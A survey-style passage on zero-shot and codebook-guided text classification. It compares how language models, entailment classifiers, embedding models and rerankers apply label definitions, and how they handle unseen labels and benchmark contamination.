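Political scientists write such rules for annotators in codebooks, which define what each category includes and excludes. According to *What is a protest anyway?*, a complete definition of "protest" has to settle points such as a minimum size, the location and whether violent crowds count. Projects settle these points differently. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person, while the event scheme CAMEO excludes them. A classifier that uses the usual meaning of "protest" would produce the same data for both projects, despite their different definitions.

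Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, tested whether language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters apply the codebook in their prompt. Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B could find the rules, since they matched definitions copied from the codebook with their labels, but they had more trouble applying them. Both models did worse when "LABEL_1" replaced a name such as "riot" or "assassination", and when the names were swapped. They also did badly when a rule excluded any document that mentioned an elephant.

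Mistral labelled a sentence about education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook excludes education from that category. In one comparison, removing the definitions from a prompt that already lacked the clarifications and examples made Mistral more accurate.

Layout also had a large effect. Rewriting the codebooks in a uniform format, with separate lines for the definition and the exceptions, raised Mistral's weighted F1 from 0.51 to 0.65 on American protests and from 0.44 to 0.53 on political violence in Pakistan.

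Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, measured how much label names influence a model by giving every definition in a codebook the name of another category. If the definition of a march is now labelled "rally", a model that follows the codebook should answer "rally" for a march. The table shows, in per cent, how often Mistral-7B did this, how often it used the original name, and how often a random choice would match the definition.

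| Dataset | Labels | Follows the definition | Keeps the original name | Other label or invalid | Random match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 8 | 10.8 | 55.8 | 33.5 | 12.5 |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12 | 12.9 | 20.9 | 66.2 | 8.3 |
| Party manifestos | 49 | 3.2 | 30.3 | 66.5 | 2.0 |

The model's answers matched the new definitions barely more often than chance. The new definitions still affected its answers, since on two datasets most answers fitted neither version of the definitions. With the correct codebook, adding definitions raised the model's weighted F1 from 0.449 to 0.548 on the Pakistani data but made almost no difference on the American protest data.

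Fine-tuning on labelled texts increased agreement with the original names for both models on all three datasets, by 5 to 29 points. Agreement with the reassigned definitions rose reliably in only one of the six cases, by 2 points. A model can therefore classify more accurately without getting better at applying the definitions it is given. Training a model specifically to follow definitions may work better. *Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding* (2026) reports that a speech model learned to follow definitions whose names had been swapped.

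Swapping label names is a harsh test, since even a person who read that "rally" means a march might suspect a printing error. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025), GPT-4 sometimes declined to answer when definitions conflicted with names. Mishra and colleagues point out that their test doesn't cover the usual case in codebooks, where a category keeps its name but its boundary changes.

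### When only the boundary moves

Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, tested this with Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5, which are newer and mostly larger models. They collected rival definitions of six concepts, including protest, terrorism and hate speech, had each model label the same texts under each definition, and counted how many answers changed. Because any rewording can change answers, they also paraphrased some definitions without changing the criteria.

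For every concept and every model, switching to a rival definition changed 1.8 to 7.0 times as many answers as paraphrasing did. Two definitions of assassination that differ only in whether failed attempts count led to different answers on 20% to 29% of the texts. Replacing one of them with the Red Cross definition of targeted killing changed the answers on 48% to 64%. These models evidently don't rely only on the usual meaning of the word.

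However, the largest effect is misleading. Claude Sonnet 5 changed 61% of its answers about fake news, but the texts were single sentences without the facts about the publisher that some definitions require. Under most definitions, it gave nearly every text the same answer.

Rewording one definition of protest without changing its meaning also changed 16.5% of Claude Sonnet 5's answers, though some may have changed because the model doesn't always answer the same prompt in the same way. The counts also don't measure whether the right answers changed. For example, a model given a new rule about failed attempts could relabel the wrong killings. Checking this would require texts that experts had labelled under both definitions.

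## Accuracy on seen and unseen labels compared

If a classifier is right 73% of the time on labels it was trained on and 44% of the time on new ones, some of the difference may be because the new labels are harder. A fair comparison tests the same labels twice, once with the classifier trained on them and once with it trained only on other labels.

Yin and colleagues built two training sets from the Yahoo! topics, and the topics seen in one run are unseen in the other, which makes this comparison possible. The two halves are called the Health group and the Sports group below, after one topic in each. The researchers split the emotions and the emergencies the same way.

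The table compares two models. The first is BERT trained directly on pairs of a text and a label to accept the correct label and reject the other seen labels. The second learned entailment from MNLI before the same training. Scores are percentages, with accuracy used for topics and weighted F1 for the rest.

| Labels scored | BERT, seen | BERT, unseen | Entailment first, seen | Entailment first, unseen |
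|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics, Health group | 72.6 | 34.9 | 70.9 | 45.3 |
| Topics, Sports group | 80.6 | 44.3 | 77.3 | 52.1 |
| Emotions, with anger and fear | 35.6 | 14.2 | 33.4 | 21.4 |
| Emotions, with joy and surprise | 37.1 | 17.5 | 33.9 | 26.6 |
| Emergencies, with water and medical help | 72.4 | 42.9 | 74.8 | 47.8 |
| Emergencies, with food and shelter | 63.8 | 48.4 | 68.4 | 53.4 |

Within a single run, the loss on unseen topics looks very uneven. BERT trained on the Health group scored 28 points lower on unseen topics than on seen ones, while BERT trained on the Sports group scored 46 points lower. The Sports topics are easier, which shrinks the first difference and inflates the second. If *s* is a group's score when seen and *u* its score when unseen, the loss in the first run is

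*s*<sub>Health</sub> − *u*<sub>Sports</sub> = (*s*<sub>Health</sub> − *u*<sub>Health</sub>) + (*u*<sub>Health</sub> − *u*<sub>Sports</sub>)

28.3 = 37.7 − 9.4

The first bracket is the accuracy lost from not having seen the labels in training, and the second is the difference in difficulty between the two groups of labels. BERT's accuracy was 38 points lower on the Health topics when they were unseen than when they were seen, and 36 points lower on the Sports topics. For the model that was first trained on entailment, the drops were 26 and 25 points.

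The comparison is less exact for emotions and emergencies, because the none class seems to count as unseen in both runs. A program that always answers "joy" learns nothing from training, yet it scores 18.5% when joy's group is seen and 13.3% when it is unseen. Still, both models lost accuracy on every group.

Another way to even out difficulty is to draw the unseen labels at random and repeat the test. *Generalized Zero-shot Intent Detection via Commonsense Knowledge* (2021) does this for customers' intents and averages ten runs, whereas an earlier study had picked the unseen intents by hand. *Exploring Description-Augmented Dataless Intent Classification* (2024) notes that such tests usually have far fewer unseen labels than seen ones, so they show little about how well a model transfers to a large and varied set of new labels.

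### What training on other topics adds

Adding up word vectors, with no training on topics, scored 28.1% on the Health group and 43.3% on the Sports group. BERT trained on 650,000 labelled questions about the other five topics scored 34.9% and 44.3%, a lead of only 7 points on Health and 1 point on Sports. When BERT was trained on entailment before the labelled questions, its lead over word vectors was 17 points on Health and 9 points on Sports.

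The entailment models were also evaluated on the same test without any topic training, so their scores before and after training can be compared. Averaging the scores for the two unseen groups gives one figure for all ten topics, each scored when the model had no examples of it.

| Entailment data | No topic training (%) | Trained on the other five topics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 37.9 | 48.7 |
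| FEVER | 40.1 | 47.2 |
| RTE | 43.8 | 43.0 |

Training examples from other topics seem to have helped two of the three models. But even the MNLI model's 11-point gain is uncertain, because Ma and colleagues found that retraining alone can change such a model's topic score by more than 20 points.

### The pull towards seen labels

Low accuracy on unseen topics can mean that the model can't identify them, or that it can but still ranks a topic from training higher. During training, the correct answer was always one of five topics, and the other five never appeared, even as wrong answers. For a question about government spending, the model has been trained on thousands of similar questions labelled "Business & Finance" and none labelled "Politics & Government".

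Researchers in image recognition met this problem earlier. *Generating Visual Representations for Zero-Shot Classification* (2017) lists four tests, which classify items from either seen or unseen classes, using either that group's labels alone or the full list. Comparing the scores for unseen items with the short and full lists would show how much accuracy falls because the model chooses seen labels instead, although a longer list is also harder in itself. Yin and colleagues report only scores with the full list, so readers can't use their results to separate the two explanations.

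Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*, showed that classifiers built for tests with only unseen classes do badly once seen classes join the list. They proposed a correction that subtracts a fixed amount *γ* from the score of every seen class:

*ŷ* = argmax<sub>*y*</sub> [*s*(*x*, *y*) − *γ* · 1(*y* is seen)]

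The last factor is 1 for a seen class and 0 for an unseen one. Raising *γ* corrects some errors on items from unseen classes but causes new errors on items from seen ones, so a single accuracy figure can hide low accuracy on one of the two groups. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) therefore uses the harmonic mean of the two accuracies. A classifier that scores 80% on seen classes and 0% on unseen ones has an ordinary average of 40% but a harmonic mean of zero. *A statistical approach to bias in zero-shot learning* (2026) calls the bias toward seen classes persistent and, for handwritten words, restricts each choice to either the seen or the unseen vocabulary.

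Yin and colleagues' own correction is a margin for cases where the model accepts both a seen and an unseen label. The seen label is chosen only if its probability is more than 0.05 higher. Suppose the news agency has trained its cross-encoder on sport and business, and the tremor report gets 0.93 for business and 0.90 for natural disaster. The difference is 0.03, so the report is classified as natural disaster. If natural disaster had scored 0.40, the model would have rejected that label and the margin would not have applied.

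The margin complicates the comparison between the two models, and the paper reports no results without it. According to the paper's description, the entailment models used the margin, while the directly trained BERT took the most probable topic. A margin lowers scores on seen labels and raises them on unseen ones, and the two models differ in the same way on topics. The margin probably isn't the whole explanation, because the RTE model used the same one and beat BERT by only 1 and 6 points on unseen topics, compared with 8 and 10 for the MNLI model.

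In a footnote, Ma and colleagues also object that the development set, on which Yin and colleagues chose the value 0.05, contains 6,000 labelled questions for each of the ten topics, including the supposedly unseen ones. They call this flawed as a basis for any claim about unseen labels. The objection is right in principle, though choosing one number can't leak much information about those labels. Using the same set to decide which version of a model to keep would leak more, and Yin and colleagues don't mention whether they did.

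If the unseen labels are removed from the development set, the correct label is always a seen one, so a margin can only lower accuracy and the best value would be zero. The agency would have to treat a label it already has as unseen. It could train without its business reports, add "business" as a new label, and pick the margin that gives the best results, in the hope that the same margin will work for "natural disaster".

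### Event types learned from other event types

*Zero-Shot Transfer Learning for Event Extraction* tested how the number of event types seen in training affects performance on unseen types. It trained a system on the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most common event types in ACE and always tested it on the same 23 others. The system turns an event's trigger and arguments (its participants) into one vector, turns each type's name and roles into another, and chooses the closest type. In this test, the system received the triggers and arguments and only had to classify them.

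| Types seen in training | Labelled training events | Right type ranked first (%) | Right type in top five (%) | Right role ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 953 | 4.0 | 32.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1,803 | 7.0 | 36.8 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 2,033 | 20.1 | 46.5 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 2,537 | 33.5 | 68.3 | 14.7 |

When attacks were the only seen type, the system did no better than guessing. Increasing the seen types from three to five added only 13% more events but almost tripled the accuracy, so the variety of labels seems to matter more than the number of examples. The choice of labels may matter too, since one of the two added types was arrest, and nearly half of the 23 test types are also legal events, such as trials, fines and appeals.

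A second experiment tested the effect of resemblance directly by training the system on four legal types (arrest, indictment, conviction and execution) and having it classify other types. It correctly classified 68% to 74% of events in three new legal types. For non-legal types, accuracy ranged from 0% for founding an organisation to 88% for injuries, with 3% for transport and 61% for phone calls and letters. The paper concludes that unseen types are easier the more they resemble seen ones. The averages support this, but injury scored highest despite not being a legal type. The experiment also didn't test any type after training on a different group, so transport, for example, may be hard whatever the system has seen.

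The system also overfitted the seen types, and its designers addressed this during training instead of adding a margin afterwards. They added events that belong to no seen type to the training data, and changed the loss to push the scores of seen types for such an event below the score of the type that fits it best.

Training on examples of some event types can replace much of the labelling needed for others. After training on ten types, the system found and classified events of 23 unseen types about as well as a supervised network trained on 500 labelled events of those 23 types. The test had only 129 events, though, so a single event could change recall by almost a point. On argument roles, the system reached an F1 score of 15.8, compared with 29.0 for the better of two supervised systems. In the same experiment, the candidates also included more than a thousand types from FrameNet, a dictionary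 of situations. A linguist checked 200 of the events assigned to these types and judged 40.9% correct.

In *Query and Extract*, Wang and colleagues used the same division into ten seen and 23 unseen types with a stronger model. BERT receives the sentence together with the name of one event type and predicts whether each word expresses that type. The model's F1 score for triggers of unseen types was 47.8, compared with 31.6 for an adapted version of Du and Cardie's question-answering system. When trained on all 33 types, the model scored 73.6. The gap between 73.6 and 47.8 isn't a fair measure of the accuracy lost on unseen types, because the higher score includes the ten most common types and the fully trained model was also given typical trigger words from the labelled examples.

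The model's performance varied widely across the unseen event types. It did very well on marriages, divorces, trials and fines, and worse on lawsuits, indictments, demonstrations and bankruptcies. Wang and colleagues suggest that some type names are more explicit than others and that some events are described in more varied words. The nine divorces in the test used only two different triggers, while seven demonstrations used six.

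They also trained on one event collection and tested on the other, which changes the texts and annotation rules but few of the labels. Training on ACE instead of ERE lowered the trigger score on ERE by only 4.5 points, from 60.4 to 55.9, even though ERE has several types that ACE lacks. Training on ERE instead of ACE lowered the score on ACE by about 20 points, from 73.6 to 53.9, although ERE covers 31 of ACE's 33 types.

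### Training on many label sets

The mirrored topics come from one website and answer one question. *Label Agnostic Pre-training for Zero-shot Text Classification* (Clarke, Heng and colleagues, 2023) introduces a wider test called UTCD, which has 18 datasets split equally among sentiment, intents and topics. Models train on nine of the datasets and are then tested on the other nine without further training.

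The simplest model, a BERT cross-encoder, averaged 81.9% on new texts from the nine training datasets and 53.2% on the nine new datasets. These are different labels, so difficulty could again be the cause, but two other systems suggest that it isn't. BERT classifiers trained separately on each dataset averaged 83.4% on the first nine and 88.4% on the second nine, so the new datasets are, if anything, easier to learn. BART trained on MNLI, which had seen neither group, scored 46.1% and 44.8%. Compared with BART, the cross-encoder gained 36 points where it had seen the labels and 8 where it hadn't. (BART is a different and larger network, so these gains are rough.)

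Clarke and colleagues suspected that models memorise particular labels without learning whether a label set describes sentiment, intent or topic. They call this the aspect, and tried two ways of teaching it. Implicit training adds a marker for the aspect to the input. Explicit training first teaches the model to predict the aspect of each text, then trains it on the labels.

| Training of the cross-encoder | Sentiment (%) | Intent (%) | Topic (%) | All nine new datasets (%) |
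|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 68.6 | 21.5 | 53.2 |
| Implicit aspect | 68.6 | 69.0 | 23.0 | 53.5 |
| Explicit aspect | 66.3 | 67.7 | 31.4 | 55.1 |

Explicit training raised the cross-encoder's average accuracy by 2 points. The whole gain came from the topic datasets, especially a collection of European Union laws, on which accuracy rose from 28.7% to 44.5%. Accuracy fell on all three sentiment datasets and on two of the three intent datasets. Explicit training made no difference on average for the embedding model and raised GPT-2's average by about 1 point. Failure to recognize the aspect (topic, sentiment or intent) therefore seems to explain little of the 35-point gap between the cross-encoder and classifiers trained on the new datasets.

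Familiar label words are a more likely explanation. Clarke and colleagues found the best results on the new datasets whose labels shared the most words with the training labels, and this overlap falls from sentiment to intent to topic. For example, Amazon reviews are labelled positive or negative, and the model had already learned both words from tweets. But the three aspects also differ in other ways. The new topic datasets contain laws, patents and financial complaints, which are unlike anything in training. On patents, which have nine labels, the ordinary cross-encoder scored 13.6%, hardly better than guessing.

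One result shows why a model's input needs to indicate which question it is answering. Clarke and colleagues trained a single BERT classifier on many datasets at once, with labels as numbers in one output layer. It scored 24.9% on financial news sentences labelled for sentiment, compared with 97.2% for a classifier trained on that dataset alone. The single classifier had also learned labels for other financial texts, and nothing in the sentences indicated that the question was about sentiment. Clarke and colleagues' zero-shot models, which receive the possible labels as words, all scored above 60%.

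### "Unseen" for a model trained on the web

Yin and colleagues could remove five topics from a training set, but nobody can remove a topic such as "sports" from the web text used to train large language models. These models may also have read Yahoo! questions, film reviews and whole benchmark files with their answers. The use of "zero-shot" has shifted accordingly. Li and Flanigan (2023) note in *Task Contamination* that the term once meant predicting classes absent from training, but that most recent work uses it for a model that has had no examples of the task.

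Even that weaker condition often isn't met. Li and Flanigan tested 12 language models, the latest from early 2023, on 16 classification tasks, comparing datasets released before each model's training data was collected with datasets released afterwards. Models did significantly better on the older datasets at beating the majority baseline, which always gives the most common label. The newer tasks weren't harder for fine-tuned models, so rising difficulty doesn't explain the difference.

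They then asked the models to write out training examples. The GPT-3 models from text-davinci-002 onwards produced examples for SST-2 and RTE, two datasets that appear throughout research on entailment classifiers. The model significantly beat the baseline in only one of the 51 remaining model-dataset combinations, which showed no sign of contamination.

It is easy to read too much into that figure. Going by the paper's dates, only seven of the 51 combinations involve the three newest GPT-3 models. Most of the others involve early or openly available models, and the open ones scored close to the baseline on old datasets too. Models without instruction training can't produce examples on request, so the absence of examples proves little about them. The evidence from individual datasets is also noisy. Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, had eight SST-2 examples in its fine-tuning data and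 scored 14.6 points higher than LLaMA on SST-2, but it scored 24.2 points higher on a dataset for which the search found no examples.

Li and Flanigan point out that many test texts are probably in the training data, but that what matters for classification is whether their labels appeared with them. For most models, outsiders can't check this. *CoreEval* (2025) describes this problem for sentiment, stance and emotion datasets, and adds that searching for matching strings misses paraphrases. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), test items also reach training data through blog posts, teaching materials and instruction-tuning sets. New benchmarks help only briefly, since people soon copy them to other repositories and forums, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes.

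The clearest measurements come from Olmo 3, a model whose makers publish its training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched that data for semantic duplicates, which pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, both programming benchmarks. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

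They also ran an experiment with a split much like Yin and colleagues'. They divided each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half and tested it on both. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both the seen and unseen halves. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, roughly the natural rate they estimated, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed flat, although the one paired with MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 was close to guessing before and after fine-tuning.

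These are reasoning and programming tests, and nobody has shown effects of that size for text classification. But if the effects carry over, removing every test item from the training data wouldn't be enough to make the test zero-shot. A model trained on half of the Yahoo! questions and their topics could do better on the other half because it had learned how topics are assigned in that dataset, and its higher score would look like zero-shot skill.

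The agency is better placed than most researchers to run a clean test, because its editors can label reports written after the model's training data was collected and keep them unpublished. The training data will still include the words "natural disaster" and thousands of stories about earthquakes, but it can't show how these editors distinguish a disaster story from a business story about a closed port.

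## Rerankers, embedding models and large language models on the same task

Entailment models were long the usual choice for zero-shot classification, but several newer kinds of model can also score how well a label fits a text. In March 2026, Aarab published scores for 38 models on the 22 datasets of BTZSC. Every model received the same label wordings, which Laurer and colleagues had written as hypotheses for entailment models. One wording for Amazon reviews is "The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is positive".

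Six of the datasets are about sentiment, three about intent and two about emotion. Aarab classes the other 11 as topic datasets. Every text has exactly one correct label, so models never have to reject every label, as they would for the agency's museum report.

### How each kind of model scores a label

The entailment models choose the label with the highest entailment score. For models with three outcomes, Aarab combines the scores to rank the labels by the probability of entailment.

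An embedding model turns the text into a vector *t* and each label's wording into a vector *v<sub>y</sub>*. The score is their cosine similarity:

*s*(*x*, *y*) = (*t* · *v<sub>y</sub>*) / (|*t*| |*v<sub>y</sub>*|)

Embedding models learn to give related texts similar vectors. E5, for example, was trained on 270 million text pairs. A program can compute the label vectors once and reuse them for every text.

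A reranker comes from web and document search, where it reorders a list of documents by their relevance to a query. For classification, the text takes the place of the query and the label wordings take the place of the documents. Older rerankers are cross-encoders that output a relevance score. Qwen3-Reranker is a language model that reads an instruction, the text and one label wording, and has to answer "yes" or "no". If *a*<sub>yes</sub> and *a*<sub>no</sub> are its raw scores for those two words, the label's score is

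*p*<sub>yes</sub> = exp(*a*<sub>yes</sub>) / (exp(*a*<sub>yes</sub>) + exp(*a*<sub>no</sub>))

A reranker therefore works much like an entailment model: it processes the text and the label together and needs one pass per label. But relevance is a looser standard than entailment, which may suit classification better. A request for a table for four is relevant to "book a restaurant" even if it doesn't strictly imply a restaurant.

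An instruction-tuned model is a large language model that has learned to follow written instructions. Aarab gives it the text and a multiple-choice list, with a single character in front of each label. The program reads the model's raw score *a<sub>k</sub>* for each of the *K* characters as the next word and ignores all other words:

*p*(*y<sub>k</sub>* | *x*) = exp(*a<sub>k</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*a<sub>j</sub>*)

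Suppose the tremor report gets scores of 1 for A (sport), 3 for B (business) and 5 for C (natural disaster). The probabilities are then 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87. The model covers the whole list in one pass and can't give an answer that isn't on it.

Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Topical Text Classification with LLMs*, had the language model Flan-T5 write out the label's name instead. Their program allowed only words that could continue a valid label. If the labels were "world news" and "tv and film" and the model began with "world", the next word had to be "news". For texts with several labels, they gave the model each label and its negation, such as "sports" and "not sports", and used the label's probability as its score.

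### The best model of each kind

The table gives macro F1 for the best model of each kind, averaged over the datasets.

| Kind of model | Best model | Parameters | Topic | Sentiment | Intent | Emotion | All 22 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned encoder | BERT, large | 340 million | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Entailment cross-encoder | DeBERTa-v3, large | 304 million | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
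| Embedding model | GTE, large | 434 million | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Instruction-tuned model | Mistral-Nemo | 12.2 billion | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Reranker | Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 8 billion | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

The reranker leads by 5 points, but it is about 26 times as large as the best entailment model. The smaller Qwen3-Reranker, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores 0.61, level with the best entailment and embedding models. A fairer comparison uses models built on the same network but trained differently.

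| Network | Entailment | Embedding | Reranker | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, base | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.58 | – |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | – | 0.58 | 0.61 | – |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | – | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

On ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT, training the network as an embedding model or a reranker, both methods borrowed from search, beats entailment training by 5 to 6 points. Embedding models and rerankers score about the same on small networks, but on the largest network the reranker is 13 points ahead. A more powerful network evidently helps most when it can process the text and the label together. The two models were also trained on different examples, which could contribute to the gap.

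For the instruction-tuned models, size matters less than the averages suggest. Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-4B are almost the same size but score 0.43 and 0.65. Mistral-Nemo has three times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B and scores only 2 points higher.

Aarab concludes that entailment cross-encoders have reached a plateau, but the ones he tested were trained only on entailment pairs. His comparison of 38 models doesn't include Laurer's 2024 DeBERTa classifier, which was also trained on synthetic classification texts. That classifier averaged 0.676 on the 28 datasets from which Aarab selected his 22. BART scored almost the same on both collections (0.497 and 0.51), so Laurer's classifier would probably rank near Mistral-Nemo. The plateau may therefore be due more to the training data than to the method.

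Gretz and colleagues got similar results with 23 collections of topics, some with 99 or 150 labels. They fine-tuned models on some of the collections and tested them on the rest. The fine-tuned models scored well above the same kinds of models without this training, even though the test categories were new.

### A second set of datasets

Aarab repeated the test on eight English datasets from MTEB, a benchmark mainly for embedding models. He measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's *τ*, which is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. The result was 0.69, so about 85% of the pairs were in the same order.

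The benchmarks are not fully independent, because three of the eight datasets (IMDb, BANKING77 and MASSIVE) are also in BTZSC. The best reranker again came first, with a score of 0.71. The best embedding models scored 0.67 and the best instruction-tuned models 0.62, the reverse of their order on BTZSC. The best entailment model scored 0.56. Whether a language model or an embedding model does better therefore depends on the datasets.

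### From two labels to 77

Averages also hide how much the models' performance differs on long label sets. The next table gives macro F1 for the same five models, with the number of labels in brackets. The speeches are State of the Union addresses by American presidents, and MASSIVE contains requests to a voice assistant.

| Model | Amazon reviews (2) | AG News (4) | Yahoo topics (10) | Speeches (21) | Party manifestos (56) | MASSIVE (59) | BANKING77 (77) |
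|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, untuned | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| DeBERTa, entailment | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| GTE, embedding | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

The four trained models score within 3 points of one another when they label reviews as positive or negative. On bank customers' requests, which have 77 labels, their scores range from 0.24 to 0.69, and a reranker does nearly three times as well as an entailment model. A developer who tested only on the reviews would see almost no difference between those two models.

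Some decline is inevitable, because guessing scores about 0.5 with two equally common labels and about 0.01 with 77. But the number of labels can't explain every difference in scores. All four trained models do better on the 77 banking requests than on the 56 manifesto categories. The best reranker scores 0.49 on a dataset with six emotions and 0.48 on one with 32. It scores only 0.36 on TrueTeacher, which has two labels for whether a summary agrees with its source article. Always giving the same answer would score about 0.33 there if the labels were equally common.

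Mistral-Nemo's low scores on the two longest sets may come partly from the multiple-choice format. The letters are unrelated to the meanings of the labels, so the model has to keep track of dozens of arbitrary pairings. Qwen3-4B's results on BANKING77 would fit this explanation. Its average precision is 0.74 but its average recall is 0.42, which suggests that it assigns many requests to a few options. It got 40% of the requests right, while the similar-sized Qwen3.5-4B got 69% right in the 2026 test by Wu and colleagues, described earlier. Qwen3.5-4B is newer and had a different prompt, so it isn't clear how much the format matters.

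Mistral-Nemo has the highest topic average in the benchmark, but seven of the 11 "topic" datasets are two-way classification tasks, such as deciding whether a Wikipedia comment contains a threat. Averaging those seven separately from the four datasets of actual subjects (AG News, Yahoo topics, speeches and manifestos) gives a different ranking.

| Model | Seven two-way questions | Four sets of subjects |
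|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, entailment | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| GTE, embedding | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The language model does no better on subjects than an embedding model with less than a twentieth of its parameters. It does better on the two-way questions, such as the one on threats, where it scores 0.83 and the embedding model scores 0.38. A statement and its negation share nearly all their words, so an embedding model probably gives them similar vectors and has little basis for choosing between them.

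For an agency that sorts news by subject, the embedding model requires less computation than the large reranker. The reranker is more accurate, but it has to run an 8-billion-parameter network once for every label. Most of the models in the benchmark that are above the median in both accuracy and speed are embedding models.

### Does skill at entailment predict skill at classification?

Aarab also tested whether models that judge entailment better also classify better. He had every model score pairs from five entailment datasets using its usual method. He then measured AUC-ROC, which here is the chance that an entailed pair scores higher than a neutral or contradictory one. This measure works for cosine similarities as well as probabilities.

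Among entailment cross-encoders, macro F1 on BTZSC rises almost linearly with entailment AUC-ROC. The instruction-tuned models follow a similar pattern. The trend is weaker for rerankers, several of which classify well with only moderate entailment scores. Embedding models show no clear relationship between the two.

Embedding models' entailment scores are poor predictors of their classification scores, partly because the entailment scores barely vary while the classification scores vary widely. Cosine similarity also ignores the order of the two sentences, which matters for entailment. "The airline's profits doubled last year" entails "The airline made a profit", but not the reverse. An embedding model must give both orders the same score unless it encodes a sentence differently as a premise than as a hypothesis. Aarab suggests that classification with these models depends on how well the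 vectors separate closely related topics.

The strong relationship among the other models doesn't show that entailment skill causes good classification, because a better network or more training could improve both. Aarab averages the results of his own models over three training runs, which removes much of the variation between runs that Ma and colleagues measured. An entailment score can therefore help someone choose between DeBERTa and BERT, but not between two training runs of BERT.

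### Why untuned BERT did so much better in 2021

BERT without further training is close to guessing in Aarab's benchmark. It classifies 13% of Yahoo questions and 26% of AG News reports correctly, while guessing would get 10% and 25%. Ma and colleagues, however, reported that BERT without further training got 51% to 53% right on Yahoo and 72% to 78% on AG News.

The two studies used different parts of the model. Ma and colleagues gave BERT the text and the label's sentence together and used its next-sentence output. If *C*(*x*, *y*) is the vector BERT computes for the pair, and *w*<sub>next</sub> is the trained row of weights for "follows", the raw score is

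*s*(*x*, *y*) = *w*<sub>next</sub> · *C*(*x*, *y*)

Aarab ran BERT on the text and the label separately and compared the resulting vectors:

*s*(*x*, *y*) = cos(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

BERT's pre-training does not reward it for giving a news report and the sentence "This text is about sport" similar vectors. The low scores therefore show that these vectors are unsuitable for direct comparison. The 2021 results show that the same model can match texts with topics when its trained output is used for scoring. Aarab takes the low scores as evidence that a model needs explicit training in matching texts with labels. Next-sentence prediction appears to be enough training of that kind to sort news by topic.

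### Large models beside trained classifiers

Aarab left out models with more than 12 billion parameters because he was interested in classifiers that are fast and need little computation. Results for larger and newer models come from other tests, many of which also include the score of a classifier trained on labelled examples.

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, tested Jev, a typed decision model from the company TypeSafe. This new kind of product takes a text and a question with fixed options, and returns a probability for each option. They replaced the classifiers in published research with Jev, and kept each paper's test texts, label definitions and evaluation measure. Jev had no labelled examples from the tasks.

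Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where that method had learned from the paper's labelled data. These figures are probably lower than they would be for everyday tasks, because Šuppa and Kopčan chose 15 of their 24 papers as likely hard cases. On the median test set, Jev reached 86% of the published score.

The five test sets below have the most labels among the main results. Scores are percentages. Micro F1 pools all decisions instead of averaging over labels.

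| Label set | Labels | Measure | Jev, no examples | Published method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects of research papers | 53 | Accuracy | 79.0 | 70.2 |
| Requests to an assistant | 76 | Macro F1 | 86.0 | 95.7 |
| Relations between people, places and things | 352 | Micro F1 | 54.1 | 89.1 |
| Techniques of cyberattack | 737 | Right technique ranked first | 44.0 | 77.0 |
| Medical codes | 1,154 | Macro F1 | 32.9 | 54.0 |

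Jev beats the published method on the research subjects, but that method had trained on only a few examples per label. On the three longest sets, Jev reaches about 60% of the trained score. Across all 46 test sets, the median share of the trained score falls from 87% on sets with at most ten possible answers to 61% on sets with a hundred or more.

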